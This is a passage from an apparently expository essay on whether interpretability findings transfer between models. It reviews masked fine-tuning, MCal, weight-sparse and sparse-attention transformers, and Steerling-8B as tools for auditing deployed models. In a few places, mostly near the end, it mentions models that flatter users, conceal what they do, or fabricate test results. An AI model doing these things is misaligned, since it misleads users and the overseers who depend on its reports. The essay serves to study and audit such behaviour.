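where ŷ is the class that the original model predicts for x, and q(ŷ) is the probability that the corrected model gives this class for x′. The correction thus learns to recover the original's answer from its scores on an incomplete input. This objective has no misleading local minima, so standard training methods find the best linear correction for the data. In one set of tests, every fit took at most five seconds.

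The team tested MCal on eight medical datasets, using a vision transformer for scans and tissue images, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for exam questions, and XGBoost, a decision-tree method, for tables of patient data. MCal often reduced missingness bias more than retraining did, and accuracy on whole inputs remained comparable.

MCal's result is less surprising given that its winning version used a separate correction for each share of hidden features, such as one for 10% and another for 20%. A single correction for all levels usually did worse than retraining, though not always in longer training runs. Neither method trains directly on the bias formula, so a lower bias doesn't necessarily mean better predictions on individual inputs. But the experiments suggest that much of the distortion can be repaired without changing how the model works internally.

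MCal alters the model less than any of the other methods, and an auditor can remove it at any time. Even so, the attributions describe a composite of the model and the correction. For a single correction, the difference is easy to calculate. If hiding feature i changes the original's scores by α_i = f(x) − f(x without i), the corrected scores change by

[W f(x) + b] − [W f(x without i) + b] = W α_i.

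The constants cancel out, so each new attribution is a fixed mixture of the original's attributions for all classes. Suppose that hiding a corner of a scan lowers the original's "tumor" score by 2 and raises its "healthy" score by 1. If the corrected "tumor" score is half the original "tumor" score plus half the original "healthy" score plus a constant, it falls by only 0.5. The corner now looks much less important, perhaps rightly, even though hiding it lowered the original's "tumor" score by 2.

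When each level of masking has its own correction, the constants no longer cancel. The whole input and the masked input may get different corrections, in which case part of the attribution comes from switching between them. An auditor who uses MCal should therefore report the original model's attributions alongside the corrected ones. If they disagree, the conclusion depends on how the test handles masking.

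### Whether the model still relies on the same features

Masked training mostly preserves accuracy on whole inputs, but few researchers have directly checked whether plainly trained and masked-trained versions of a model rely on the same features. One reason is that the usual test hides parts of the input, so it is valid only for the masked-trained version. Madsen and colleagues did not measure the faithfulness of attributions for plainly fine-tuned models, because hiding words gives those models unfamiliar inputs.

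Hase and colleagues compared scores for the two kinds of model on a set of yes-or-no questions, using a random search to find the words whose removal would most reduce a model's confidence in its answer. Removing those words lowered confidence by an average of 55.8 points in the plainly trained models and 31.6 points in the masked-trained models. Hase and colleagues attribute such differences to the gaps left by removed words, which are unfamiliar to plainly trained models and make it easy to push their confidence to an extreme. But the masked-trained models may also have learned to fall back on other words. The scores can't distinguish between these explanations or show whether the two kinds of model relied on the same words.

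Jain and colleagues trained new versions of ResNet-50 and a small vision transformer on images with half of the patches missing. Masking changed the new ResNet-50's predictions much less, and its LIME explanations focused more on the foreground. Hiding the patches its explanation highlighted now had more effect than hiding random ones. The new model may have relied more on foreground objects, or the old one may have relied on them just as much, but missingness bias kept LIME from detecting it.

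The vision transformer behaved much the same with or without masked training. It divides an image into patches and processes them as a set, so the researchers could drop patches instead of painting them black. They concluded that retraining was unnecessary and that auditors could test the original model directly. Where this works, it is the best solution, because no explanation has to transfer from a retrained model to the original. But Sridhar and colleagues found that XGBoost's built-in support for missing values made the bias worse on two datasets. The two transformers may also have relied on different patches in a given image, even though their average results were similar.

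The strongest evidence that reliance on a feature can survive comes from a method designed to preserve the original's predictions. Bhalla, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Discriminative Feature Attributions*, start from a copy of the original image classifier. They alternate between searching for the smallest part of each image that is enough to keep the model's output, and training the copy to ignore the removal of everything else. The training objective is

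L = |f_new(x) − f_new(x′)| + λ |f_original(x) − f_new(x)|,

averaged over the images, where x′ is the image with the supposedly unimportant parts hidden. The first term penalizes the new model for reacting to the gaps, and the second penalizes it for departing from the original on whole images. The constant λ sets the balance between them.

In one experiment, the researchers added a faint patch of noise to every healthy chest X-ray, so that a classifier could detect pneumonia by the patch's absence. When they put the patch on the pneumonia images instead, the original classifier's accuracy dropped from 100% to 0%, which showed that it relied entirely on the patch. The modified model agreed with the original on every unaltered test image, and its attributions overlapped with the patch with a score of 0.821 out of 1. The best of four standard attribution methods scored 0.528, and the other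 three scored below 0.05.

Bhalla and colleagues also tested the modified model's attributions on the original model by hiding the pixels ranked least important and checking whether it still classified the images correctly. The attributions generally did better than those from gradient-based methods. This tests directly whether the attributions transfer, although images with hidden pixels were still somewhat unlike the original model's training data.

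This result may not generalize to masked training as a whole. The planted patch was enough to solve the task perfectly, so training gave the modified model little pressure to use anything else. Counterfactual training and masked fine-tuning also have no term that penalizes the new model for departing from the original's predictions. They train it to give the correct answers, which it may reach in a different way from the original.

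### How a fallback can hide reliance on a feature

Masked training gives a model a reason to learn fallbacks. Suppose the lender retrains its original loan classifier with masked inputs. Whenever the postcode is missing, income is the best remaining guide, so the new model learns to decide by postcode if it can see it and by income otherwise. On complete applications, its decisions are identical to the original's. A regulator could test the two models on the same 1,000 applicants:

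| Test | Decisions that change in the original | Decisions that change in the masked-trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Swap the postcode for the other one | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Hide the postcode | Unpredictable, because the gap is unfamiliar | 100 |

Hiding the postcode changes the masked-trained model's decision only for the 100 applicants whose income and postcode support different decisions. An attribution based on hiding would therefore rate postcode as unimportant for the other 900, even though the model uses it to decide every complete application. The model resembles the mice that used their visual cortex when it was available but could manage without it. The attribution is faithful in that it correctly predicts what happens when the postcode is missing. But the regulator wants to know whether the model treats applicants differently because of where they live, and hiding the postcode is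 the wrong test for that.

Swapping one realistic value for another avoids the problem because it leaves no gap in the input. The test works on the original model without retraining, and the auditor can run the same test on both models. Moving the noise patch from healthy X-rays to pneumonia X-rays was one such test. Running these tests on versions of the same model trained with and without masking, using shortcuts that are only partly reliable, would show how often masked training changes what a model relies on. Swaps are harder to design for free text, where changing one word may alter the meaning of the rest.

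### If the masked-trained model is the one in service

Madsen and colleagues insist that the developer should deploy the same model that researchers measure. This is a good reply to the transfer objection against masked fine-tuning, because nothing then needs to transfer. The same reply works for MCal if the lender or hospital uses the corrected outputs, but not for a surrogate that exists only to explain another model.

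The reply doesn't settle whether the training changes the model's behavior, so overseers would still have to repeat any earlier audit on the new model, and again after further updates. Madsen and colleagues expect that ordinary fine-tuning can make a model forget how to handle the mask marker. A developer who later fine-tunes the deployed model without masking might therefore undo the preparation without noticing any loss of accuracy.

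The method's scope is a more serious limitation for audits of chatbots. Madsen and colleagues worked with a model that had already learned to fill in masked words and only had to choose among a few answers, whereas most chatbots are trained to predict the next word and have to write at length. The researchers suggest ways to add masking to such models, including telling a chatbot that some text has been redacted, but they expect this to be harder and leave it to future work. A classifier that relies on a forbidden word therefore suits this kind of audit much better than a chatbot that flatters its users.

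## Models built to be interpretable from the start

Masked fine-tuning starts from an existing model. Some developers instead train a new model under constraints that make it easier to interpret, and compare it with an ordinary model trained separately. The ordinary model serves as the baseline, as the original does in masked fine-tuning, but the new model wasn't derived from it. Even if the two have the same loss or training data, an explanation of one applies to the other only if both training runs arrived at similar solutions.

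### Training with few connections

The weight-sparse transformers that Gao and colleagues at OpenAI described in November 2025 are small models that predict Python code. After each training step, the researchers keep the largest weights and set the rest to zero. They keep all the weights at first, then gradually reduce the share over the first half of training, to about 1 in 1,000 in the sparsest models. A weight set to zero can return if a later update makes it large enough. Ordinary models, in which almost every weight is nonzero, are called dense.

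To measure whether sparsity made the models easier to understand, the researchers wrote 20 tasks in which a model has to choose between two continuations. In one, a variable starts out as either a set or a string, and the model has to remember which in order to continue with ".add" or "+=". For each task they looked for the smallest circuit that could do it:

1. They gave every node a switch. A node is a single neuron, or a single channel through which a layer reads or writes information.
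2. Switching a node off froze it at its average activation over the training data. This is called mean ablation. The node then carries no information about the current input, but later layers still receive a typical value from it.
3. They trained the switches to reduce both the error on the task and the number of nodes left on.
4. They kept the smallest set of nodes that reached a loss of 0.15, which corresponds to a probability of about 86% for the correct answer, and counted the connections between those nodes.

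Counted this way, the circuits in sparse models were about one-sixteenth the size of those in equally good dense models. When the researchers instead ablated only the circuit, performance on the task collapsed, so the circuits were necessary as well as sufficient.

The circuit that closes quotation marks is the simplest of those worked out by hand. Two neurons read the opening mark. One is active for any quotation mark, and the other is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. A later attention head uses the first signal to find the opening mark and the second to choose the closing one. These parts have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and the circuit uses nine of them. The other 32 may serve other purposes, and some of the circuit's nodes respond to other things elsewhere in the training data.

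### Counting brackets

In another task, the model has to close a Python list. A flat list ends with one closing bracket, and a nested list ends with two. Gao and colleagues found that their sparse model does this in three steps. First, it marks each opening bracket. An attention head then averages these marks over all the text so far to measure how deeply the list is nested. Finally, a second head predicts two closing brackets if the average is above a threshold.

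An average is a poor way to count, because it also depends on the length of the text. Suppose that each opening bracket counts as 1, every other token counts as 0, and the threshold is 0.07:

| Input | Opening brackets | Tokens | Average | Predicted closing brackets | Correct number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short flat list | 1 | 20 | 0.05 | One | One |
| Short nested list | 2 | 20 | 0.10 | Two | Two |
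| Long nested list | 2 | 40 | 0.05 | One | Two |
| Flat list after a comment with a stray bracket | 2 | 20 | 0.10 | Two | One |

The last two rows are predictions that someone could make only after seeing how the circuit works, or by a lucky guess, and both came true. A stray bracket in a comment made the sparse model close a flat list twice, and long nested lists made it leave out a bracket. The second failure also occurred in the full model, before any pruning, and closely tracked the strength of the channel that carries the average.

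The researchers then gave long nested lists to dense models of similar ability, and these failed in the same way.

### A shared weakness or a shared mechanism

This is the best evidence so far that a finding about a model built for interpretability can apply to ordinary models. The researchers predicted a specific failure from the internals of one model, then found it in others whose internals they had not examined. An auditor could use a sparse model like this to decide which inputs to try on the deployed model.

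The dense models could fail in the same way without averaging over brackets. They might detect the opening brackets directly, but less reliably the further back the brackets are. Long nested lists might also be rare in the training data, in which case any small model would handle them badly. One could have predicted the same failure from the rule of thumb that small models do worse on long inputs, without knowing anything about circuits. Mayne's control experiment revealed the same problem, since explanations from unrelated models were almost as useful as a model's own.

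Three more specific tests could distinguish these possibilities. If a dense model averages, a long comment before the list should do as much harm as extra items of the same length inside it. If the model loses track of distant brackets, the comment should do little harm, because it doesn't move the brackets farther from the end of the list. Averaging also implies that adding stray opening brackets should help the model close a long nested list correctly, since they raise the average. A researcher could also look for an activation in the dense model that follows the average, raise it, and see whether the model adds the missing bracket. If all three predictions held, the dense model would very probably share the mechanism. The long-list result alone is one kind of input test, and it doesn't involve intervening inside the dense model.

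Gao and colleagues conclude only that the failure isn't peculiar to sparse models. They also compared how well sparse and dense models predict individual tokens, and found that both mostly do poorly on the same ones. The correlation was about as strong as between two dense models with different random starting weights. This suggests that sparse training doesn't produce an unusual kind of model, although tokens can be hard for any model, whatever mechanism it uses. A more direct approach is to train a sparse model with bridges that translate its activations into those of an existing dense model.

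### Whether the circuits describe even the sparse models

A circuit has to describe the sparse model accurately before anyone can apply it to a dense one. The strictest common test of this is causal scrubbing. It requires that any node the explanation treats as irrelevant can be replaced with its value on some other input, and that any two values the explanation treats as equivalent can be interchanged. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their circuits are not fully faithful by this standard. Mean ablation is a weaker version of the first requirement because it tries only one replacement value for each node. In early experiments, Gao and colleagues found the full requirement much harder to meet.

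In *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, Drori (2026) repeated the work with two-layer models trained on simple stories. On two of three tasks, the sparse models again had smaller circuits than a dense model. On the third, only two of the three sparse models did, and the difference was smaller. But Drori found that pruning can produce a circuit that the model doesn't use. He invented a nonsense task in which a sentence such as "when leo went to the woods," has to continue with "is" if the name is male and "when" if it is female. No model had learned this, yet pruning found about 30 nodes that did it with over 95% accuracy. The real task of choosing "he" or "she" took about 10 nodes.

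In another test, the model had to complete sentences such as "when leo went to the shop, mia urged him". The two names in the pruning data always had opposite genders, so the correct pronoun both matched the gender of the first name and was the opposite of the second, and a model could use either rule. The full model must have used the first rule, because it was still right 81% of the time when both names had the same gender. Drori repeated the pruning 100 times with different random settings and kept the 77 circuits that performed well on the pruning data. Many of them followed the second rule and almost always failed when the genders matched. The essay chatbot had the same problem, with two features that always agreed in the test data, but here the full model and many of the circuits cut out of it followed different rules.

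Drori set ablated nodes to zero instead of their average, which made the circuits smaller but, he suspects, less faithful. He blames the pruning method and leaves open whether sparse training itself is promising. The bracket circuit correctly predicted how the unpruned model would behave on new kinds of input, a check that many of Drori's circuits failed. An auditor should ask for the same check before relying on any pruned circuit.

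It is possible to test whether sparse models are more readable without pruning them. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, removed one weight at a time and had a language model describe the places in the text where this changed the predictions, in the form of a short program. They then restored the weight only where the description applied and calculated

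recovery = 1 − (loss with the weight partly restored − normal loss) / (loss without the weight − normal loss).

If removing a weight raises the loss from 2.000 to 2.010, and restoring it in the described places lowers the loss to 2.001, the recovery is 90%. For a description to count as good, restoring the weight in the described places had to recover at least 75% of the added loss, and restoring it everywhere else could recover at most 25%. The description also had to apply to no more than half of the text and hold up on text that the language model had not seen.

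About 15% of the nonzero weights in one of Gao's models met this standard. The fairest comparison is between two of Drori's models trained on the same stories, where the figures were 9.6% for the sparse model and 1.5% for the dense one. Sparse training helped, but most of the nonzero weights still had no short description that worked. Even with a successful description, an auditor knows only when a weight matters, not what it does.

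### A testbed with sparse activations

*Sparse Transformer* (Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina, 2026) limits the number of active neurons instead of the number of connections. Its main model has five layers and was trained on short children's stories. In each MLP layer, only the eight most active of 8,192 neurons can pass on a signal for any given token. With so few active at once, each neuron tends to specialize. For example, one responds to loud noises and another to the moral at the end of a story.

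To measure this, the researchers had a language model read the passages that most activated a neuron and write a description. Using only that description, it then sorted 20 new passages into those that activated the neuron and those that didn't, with ten of each. Guessing would score 50%. Over 100 random neurons, accuracy was 86.6% for the sparse model, 60.5% for a dense model with the same loss, and 66.7% for a dense model of the same width. The sparse and dense models all saw the same data in the same order and started from the same random seed, which makes the comparison unusually well controlled. Still, the researchers had to choose between matching loss and matching size, because the dense model with the same loss had only an eighth as many neurons per layer.

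Circuits in the sparse model were small too. For the sentence "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to", the model gave "eat" a probability of 98%. Eleven neurons reproduced 95% of that probability with all other neurons set to zero. Without those eleven, the probability fell to about a fifth of its normal value. For 14 of 15 further sentences, the team found a circuit that reached the same 95% mark with at most 50 neurons, and the median circuit had 12. Drori's results are a reason for caution, because these circuits also come from a search that sets the rest of the model to zero.

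The model is mainly meant for testing interpretability tools against a known answer. Korznikov and colleagues trained two common tools on one layer and measured how closely the units they found matched the layer's real neurons, with a score of 1 meaning a perfect match. Transcoders, which learn to rebuild a layer's output from its input, scored 0.709. Sparse autoencoders, which learn to rebuild the output from the output itself, scored 0.465. Both tools were given the true number of neurons and the number active at a time, an advantage they wouldn't have on an ordinary model, where nobody knows these numbers for the hidden features.

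A second experiment bears more directly on transfer. The team trained a dense layer of 1,024 neurons to imitate the sparse layer of 8,192. The dense layer copied the sparse layer's outputs with an error of about 8% of their variance. But a typical dense neuron mixed signals from around 150 sparse ones, and a typical sparse neuron's signal was spread over about 20 dense ones. One dense neuron helped predict both body parts and expressions of time. So an auditor who found an important neuron in the sparse layer would have no single neuron to look for in the dense one, even though the two layers produce nearly the same outputs.

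### Steerling-8B

The sparse models are research tools, while Steerling-8B, which Guide Labs described in August 2026, is much larger and meant for practical use. Madsen and colleagues at the company trained it to fill in masked tokens, varying the share that was masked, so its training included gaps like those an auditor creates by hiding a word. It writes text by filling in blocks of 64 masks.

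The concept layer splits the transformer's final activations, h, into three parts:

h = k + u + ε.

Here k is the sum of the contributions from named concepts, u is the sum from concepts that the model discovered for itself and that have no names, and ε is whatever remains. The score of a possible next word y is then

ℓ_y = k·W_y + u·W_y + ε·W_y,

where W_y is the list of weights for that word. Suppose the word "olive" gets a score of 4.0, of which 2.2 comes from a concept named "Mediterranean cuisine", 1.3 from unnamed concepts and 0.5 from the remainder. If someone removes the named concept from the sum, the score drops by exactly 2.2.

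The three parts add up exactly because the remainder is defined as whatever the concepts leave over, so they would do so even if the concepts contributed almost nothing. Guide Labs therefore measures how much of the score passes through concepts, and reports 87.6%. But that figure combines named and unnamed concepts, so the share an auditor can read may be much smaller. There are three times as many unnamed concepts as named ones, and a single prediction can draw on up to 32 named and 128 unnamed concepts.

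A concept's name can also be incomplete. Madsen and colleagues give the example of a concept called "sports" that also carries information about gender. Removing it would change the output by exactly the predicted amount, but an auditor checking for gender bias would see only "sports". A concept called "high income" that also encodes postcode could mislead the loan regulator in the same way. The concept layer also shows only which concepts fed into a word, while the transformer that activated those concepts is as hard to interpret as any other.

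The company defines faithfulness relative to one model and to the interventions that model's training covered. A faithful explanation of Steerling-8B therefore supports no conclusions about any other model, even one with identical benchmark scores.

Two cases show why the set of interventions matters. After the main training run, Guide Labs tried to steer the model by adding a concept's direction to its internal activations. About a third of concepts, mostly rare ones, never became active, however strongly the researchers steered. They attribute this to the lack of such changes in training. Steering worked better after they added some to a later training stage. The second case is the method for scoring input words, which moves in small steps from the mask marker to the real word. The model was trained on both endpoints but not on the blends of mask and word between them, so by the company's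 own definition, the scores need a separate check.

Guide Labs designed the model, the measures of interpretability and most of the tests, so its results need independent confirmation. Some of its evidence is mixed. When people saw the characteristic words of 100 concepts without the concepts' names, they judged that the words expressed a recognizable idea only 55% of the time, but they rated the company's names for these word lists higher than names written by other people.

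### What readability costs

Weight-sparse models need the most computation. Gao and colleagues estimate that training and using them takes 100 to 1,000 times as much as for dense models of the same ability, partly because graphics chips multiply large, regular blocks of numbers and the nonzero weights are scattered. Better software could narrow the gap, but the researchers argue that even specialized chips could not close it. They also had difficulty keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. In *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, Gao calls having to train a new model a downside, which the team accepts because the resulting circuits are so clean.

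Complex behavior is a separate obstacle. When Gao announced the work, Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts AI progress, asked how it would extend to the goals and principles behind a model's important decisions, which presumably involve far more than a few neurons. According to the paper, circuits for complex behaviors would be extremely large, so people might need other AI systems to interpret them.

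Limiting active neurons is cheaper, at least in small models. Korznikov and colleagues fitted a formula to the losses of their models:

loss = 1.696 × M^(−0.038) × K^(−0.015),

where M is the width of the MLP layers relative to the rest of the model and K is the number of active neurons. Reducing K from 64 to 8 raises the loss by about 3%, and layers about 2.3 times as wide would make up for it. Nobody knows yet whether this holds for models that can do more than tell simple stories.

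For Steerling-8B, Guide Labs tried to isolate how much the concept layer hurts performance. It trained two families of small models, one that predicts the next token and one that fills in masks, each with and without the layer. As training compute grew, loss fell slightly faster in the models with the layer. The company attributes this to the layer's fixed size, which hurts the smallest models most. The layer makes up about 89% of the parameters in a model with a 10-million-parameter backbone, but only about 4% in Steerling-8B. The results are good evidence that the harm to performance doesn't grow with compute over the range tested. Extrapolating from the small models gave a predicted loss of 2.61 for Steerling-8B, slightly better than the 2.72 it achieved.

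At full size, the company compares Steerling-8B with other developers' models. Steerling-8B averages 51.6% on seven benchmarks of knowledge, common sense and mathematics, while six open models of similar size average 57.8%. The company reports this as a relative gap of about 10%, but the six include some weak older models, and the best of them, OLMo 2 7B, averages 67.3%. All six also had between 2 and 16 times as much training compute, different training data and no concept layer. The comparison therefore can't show how much the concept layer reduces ability. The layer could account for anything from none of the gap to most of it.

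The best-controlled evidence that training for interpretability can change what a model knows comes from a mistake in how Guide Labs masked tokens during training. During the main run, the company gradually increased the typical share of masked tokens from 20% to 80%. Around the halfway point, the model's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, began to fall. It eventually dropped about a quarter below its peak, although the overall loss stayed roughly level. The company then continued training from the final checkpoint in two ways, with the same data but different masking. When the masking rate varied evenly between low and high, the score rose from 29.8% to 41.6%. When the rate stayed around 80%, the score fell to 28.0%, close to the 25% expected from guessing.

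### Why matched losses say little about unwanted behavior

If a drop in general knowledge can leave loss unchanged, a change in one unwanted behavior certainly can too. In the earlier example, a tenfold change in how often a model fabricates test results altered the average divergence by only about 0.000003 nats per token. Equal loss is an even weaker guarantee of unchanged behavior than a small divergence. None of the seven benchmarks for Steerling-8B measures how often a model flatters people or conceals what it is doing.

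The sparse models can't fill this gap because they write Python code or children's stories and don't hold the kinds of conversation in which flattery or deception would matter. Gao and colleagues mention deception, refusal and goal-seeking only as subjects for future work, in which a sparse model would imitate a dense one on a narrow set of tasks. They come closest to comparing a particular behavior across sparse and dense models with the bracket failure, a coding error.

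A useful comparison would count how often the behavior occurs on prompts chosen to bring it out. It would also need several ordinary models as a baseline, because training runs differ even when the method is the same. Suppose five ordinary models, trained identically except for their random seeds, flatter users on 12% to 22% of such prompts, and a sparse model trained on the same data does so on 15%. The sparse model is within the normal range, so there is no sign that sparsity changed the behavior. If the ordinary models all fell between 19% and 21%, the same 15% would suggest that it did. Gao and colleagues used a baseline of this kind when they compared losses on individual tokens, but testing for flattery would require larger models that can hold a conversation.

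If the models differ in ability, the weaker one may flatter less because it is worse at guessing what the user wants to hear. Researchers can reduce this problem by matching the models on loss, but that requires giving them different sizes or amounts of training, which may also affect how much they flatter.

Even a perfect comparison of this sort would only tell us about training methods. It could show, for example, that sparse models flatter about as often as dense ones on average. But an auditor usually has to judge one particular deployed model, which may be the one that flatters on 22% of prompts, and a separately trained sparse model can't show why it does.

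## Making an existing model sparse and comparing it with the original

A developer can train the deployed model further until it becomes sparse. This allows a closer comparison than a separately trained model does, because researchers have the same model before and after the change and can check whether the parts that mattered in the original still matter in the sparse version.

### How sparse-attention post-training works

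An attention head links each token to itself and to earlier tokens, so that the token can take in information from them. In an ordinary head every link has some strength, so information about one word can spread across the whole text. In *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025) train existing models to switch most links off completely.

They give every link a gate that is either open or closed. For each pair of tokens, a head already computes a query q for the token that receives information and a key k for the token that supplies it. The product q·k measures how well the two match. The gate opens at random with probability

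P(open) = 1/(1 + e^(−q·k)).

A match of 2 opens the gate 88% of the time, compared with 2% for a match of −4. An open gate leaves the link at its usual strength, and a closed one blocks it. Since the gates reuse the queries and keys that the head already computes, training can start from the original weights without adding new ones. But the model can close a gate only by changing the same weights that determine its attention.

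Training minimizes the expected number of open links while keeping the loss below a limit τ, set slightly above the original's loss. The quantity to minimize is

expected number of open links + λ(loss − τ),

where λ adjusts itself. While the loss is below the limit, λ falls and training closes more links. When the loss exceeds the limit, λ rises and training repairs the predictions instead.

Draye and colleagues also found it useful to add distillation, which penalizes the KL divergence between the two models' predictions. Unlike the limit on the loss, this penalty pushes the modified model to keep the original's mistakes as well as its correct answers, which matters if the audited behavior is one of those mistakes. But the penalty is still averaged over ordinary text, so it does little to preserve a rare behavior.

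### Almost the same loss with far fewer links

The researchers retrained all the weights of GPT-2, which took one week on a single graphics processor. For the larger OLMo-7B, they used a LoRA adapter, and training took two weeks, also on a single graphics processor.

| | GPT-2 | OLMo-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 124 million | 7 billion |
| Loss of the original | 3.48 | 2.25 |
| Target loss for the sparse version | 3.50 | 2.29 |
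| Links still active | 0.22% | 0.44% |

Both sparse models finished within 0.01 of their target loss. In the sparse GPT-2, an attention head uses far fewer than one link per token on average. Its loss is higher than the original's, and the typical probability it gives to the correct token fell from about 3.08% to 3.02%. The sparse OLMo kept most of the original's performance on general benchmarks.

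These results show that the models are about as capable as before, not that they behave the same.

The circuits were much smaller in the sparse models. To find them, Draye and colleagues gave a model pairs of prompts that differed in one important detail. They ranked each head by how much replacing its activation with the one from the altered prompt changed the model's preference for the right answer. They then kept the highest-ranked heads, froze the rest, and counted how many heads it took to preserve 90% of that preference. To continue a repeated string of letters, the sparse GPT-2 needed nine heads, compared with 61 for the original. On other tasks, the sparse models needed 1.4 to 4.5 times fewer heads and 5.4 to 97 times fewer links.

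Some of this difference may come from the measurement. The researchers froze heads either at zero or at their average activation, and reported whichever gave the smaller circuit for each model. A sparse head often outputs zero anyway because most of its gates are closed, so zero is a normal input for the later layers. In the original model, zero may not be a normal input, and the disruption from unusual inputs could make more heads seem necessary.

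### How much of the original circuit remains

In an appendix, Draye and colleagues directly compare the circuits of the two GPT-2 models on two tasks: identifying which of two people receives something, and completing a year so that it is later than one mentioned earlier. For each task, they list the most important attention heads in the original model and in the sparse version. The two lists overlap by about 40% to 50%.

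They also compared individual links on 300 passages of web text. If a head in the sparse model had, say, five active links in a passage, they took the five strongest links of the same head in the original. The two sets overlapped by about 5% to 10%, compared with 2% to 5% when they paired heads at random. So a head in the sparse model resembles the same head in the original only slightly more than it resembles other heads.

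The figure for links may exaggerate how much changed. In the original GPT-2, heads in the later layers direct much of their attention to the marker at the start of the text, a pattern called an attention sink. In the sparse version, attention to this marker falls sharply after the first three layers and is close to zero from the sixth layer on. Many of the original's strongest links therefore have no counterpart in the sparse model. If those links carry little information, as researchers often suppose, losing them lowers the overlap without affecting how the model reaches its answers. Comparing the links that matter most for a task, instead of the strongest ones, would avoid this problem.

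### When reorganization is acceptable

Draye and colleagues don't regard the low overlap as a failure, because they never intended to preserve the original's circuits, which they consider too spread out to understand. They trained the model to reorganize its computation into simpler pathways, and the low overlap shows that the result is more than a pruned copy of the original.

This is a good answer if the developer deploys the sparse model, because findings about it then don't have to transfer to the original. Deployment is also more realistic here than for the weight-sparse models that OpenAI trained from scratch, because the researchers' sparse-attention software is only slightly less efficient than standard attention software.

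If half of the most important heads differ between the two models, a head that seems to cause flattery in the sparse model may have little to do with flattery in the original. An auditor who uses the sparse model as a stand-in would therefore have to test each finding on the original.

OLMo's sparse version consists of the original weights, an adapter and the gates, so a developer could attach the adapter and gates only for audits. But the auditor would then inspect the sparse version while users talked to the original.

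The reorganization also weakens the paper's broader suggestion that much of the computation in ordinary attention is redundant. Draye and colleagues base this on the finding that a model can work without more than 99% of its links. Their experiment shows that a model can learn to do this, just as Kawai's rats could press the lever without a motor cortex, but the original model may still use many of those links. Closing the same links in the original without retraining it would be a better test.

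### What overlap to expect without any modification

An overlap of 40% to 50% is hard to interpret without knowing what it would be if nothing had changed. The overlap expected by chance is also unknown, because it depends on the length of the lists, which Draye and colleagues don't report. GPT-2 has 144 heads, so two random lists of ten would share about 7% of their heads on average. Two random lists of 61, the number of heads the original needed for the copying task, would share about 42%. The reported overlap could therefore be far above chance or close to it.

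The search for a circuit is also unstable, even within one unmodified model. In *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) tested GPT-2 on a task where it had to choose a singular or plural verb after phrases built from templates such as "The [noun] from the [nouns]". The researchers found a separate circuit for each of 1,000 phrases and measured the overlap between circuits with the Jaccard index, the number of connections in both circuits divided by the number in either. The templates fell into two groups. Circuits within a group overlapped substantially, but circuits from different groups shared almost no connections.

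In one example, the circuit for "The senators like to watch television shows and" had 712 connections, and the circuit for "The teachers the parent" had 754. They shared about 164, a Jaccard index of 12.6%. The researchers then ran the second phrase while letting only the first phrase's circuit respond to it. The full model had given the correct verb forms a probability 12 percentage points higher than the incorrect ones, but with only the first phrase's circuit, the incorrect forms were 22 points more probable. So an explanation can fail to transfer from one sentence to another within a single model, even without retraining.

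Wu and colleagues tested whether a sparse model has to use the same circuit for every wording of a task. They used the sparse and dense models that OpenAI had released and two tasks, closing quotation marks and distinguishing "else" from "elif" in Python. Each circuit contained about 5.2% of a model's connections, so two random circuits of that size would have a Jaccard index of about 3%.

| Average overlap between templates | Dense models | Sparse models |
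|---|---|---|
| Closing quotation marks | 37% to 38% | 21% to 34% |
| "Else" or "elif" | 39% to 42% | 32% to 45% |

The sparse models mostly had lower overlap than the dense ones. Among the sparse models, those with fewer nonzero weights had higher overlap between templates, but also between circuits for the two tasks. This suggests that these models reuse the same parts for many purposes rather than solving each task in a single way.

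None of these figures can serve as the missing baseline for Draye's comparison. Wu and colleagues compared individual connections, of which GPT-2 has tens of thousands, and lists drawn from only 144 heads should overlap more easily. The measures may differ too. If two lists of equal length share 45% of their heads, their Jaccard index is only 29%. A usable baseline would require several comparisons with the original's list of important heads:

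| List to compare with the original's | What would lower the overlap |
|---|---|
| The original, with new examples from the same templates | Noise in the search |
| The original, with different templates | The model's different handling of different wordings |
| A copy with the same extra training but no pressure to close links | Further training of any kind |
| The sparse version | The pressure to close links, in addition to noise and further training |

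Suppose the original's list overlaps by 90% with a second list from new examples, by 85% with the retrained copy's list, and by 45% with the sparse version's list. That would mean sparsity caused a large reorganization. If the first two figures were 55% and 50%, and the third were still 45%, sparsity would have changed little that an auditor could detect by this method.

The third row is the most important, and Draye and colleagues already have suitable models for it. In a preliminary test on long texts, they trained a dense and a sparse version of Llama 3.2 1B on the same data. The two retrieved hidden information equally well, with accuracies of 91.8% and 91.9% on one test. The researchers compared only the models' performance, not their circuits.

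Earlier research gives some reason to expect a high overlap for the retrained copy. Shao, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Differentiable Faithfulness Alignment for Cross-Model Circuit Transfer*, cite studies in which fine-tuning often strengthened existing mechanisms instead of replacing them. If the same happened in GPT-2, most of the reorganization would come from the pressure to close links.

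### Testing findings on the original instead of counting overlap

Shao and colleagues avoid the problem of overlap by testing whether one model's circuit helps predict which parts of another model matter. They start with importance scores for each attention head and MLP layer in a small model, then use a learned table of weights to convert these into scores for the parts of a larger model. To test the converted scores, they keep the larger model's highest-scoring parts, replace the activations of the rest with those from an altered prompt, and measure how much of the behavior remains. They repeat this for circuits of different sizes and combine the results into one number.

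Circuits transferred from a Llama 3 model with 1 billion parameters to one with 3 billion scored an average of 0.44 over six tasks, using a table of weights that had not been trained on the task being tested. Random weights scored 0.25, and circuits found directly in the larger model scored 0.38. Scrambling the small model's scores removed most of the benefit, so the method did use information from the small model. It worked much less well for other pairs of models. On a multiple-choice task, transferring from the 1-billion to the 8-billion Llama model scored 0.51 at best, while circuits found directly in the larger model scored 1.02. For three pairs of Qwen models, the best transfer scores were 0.30 to 0.37, while the direct method scored more than 1.

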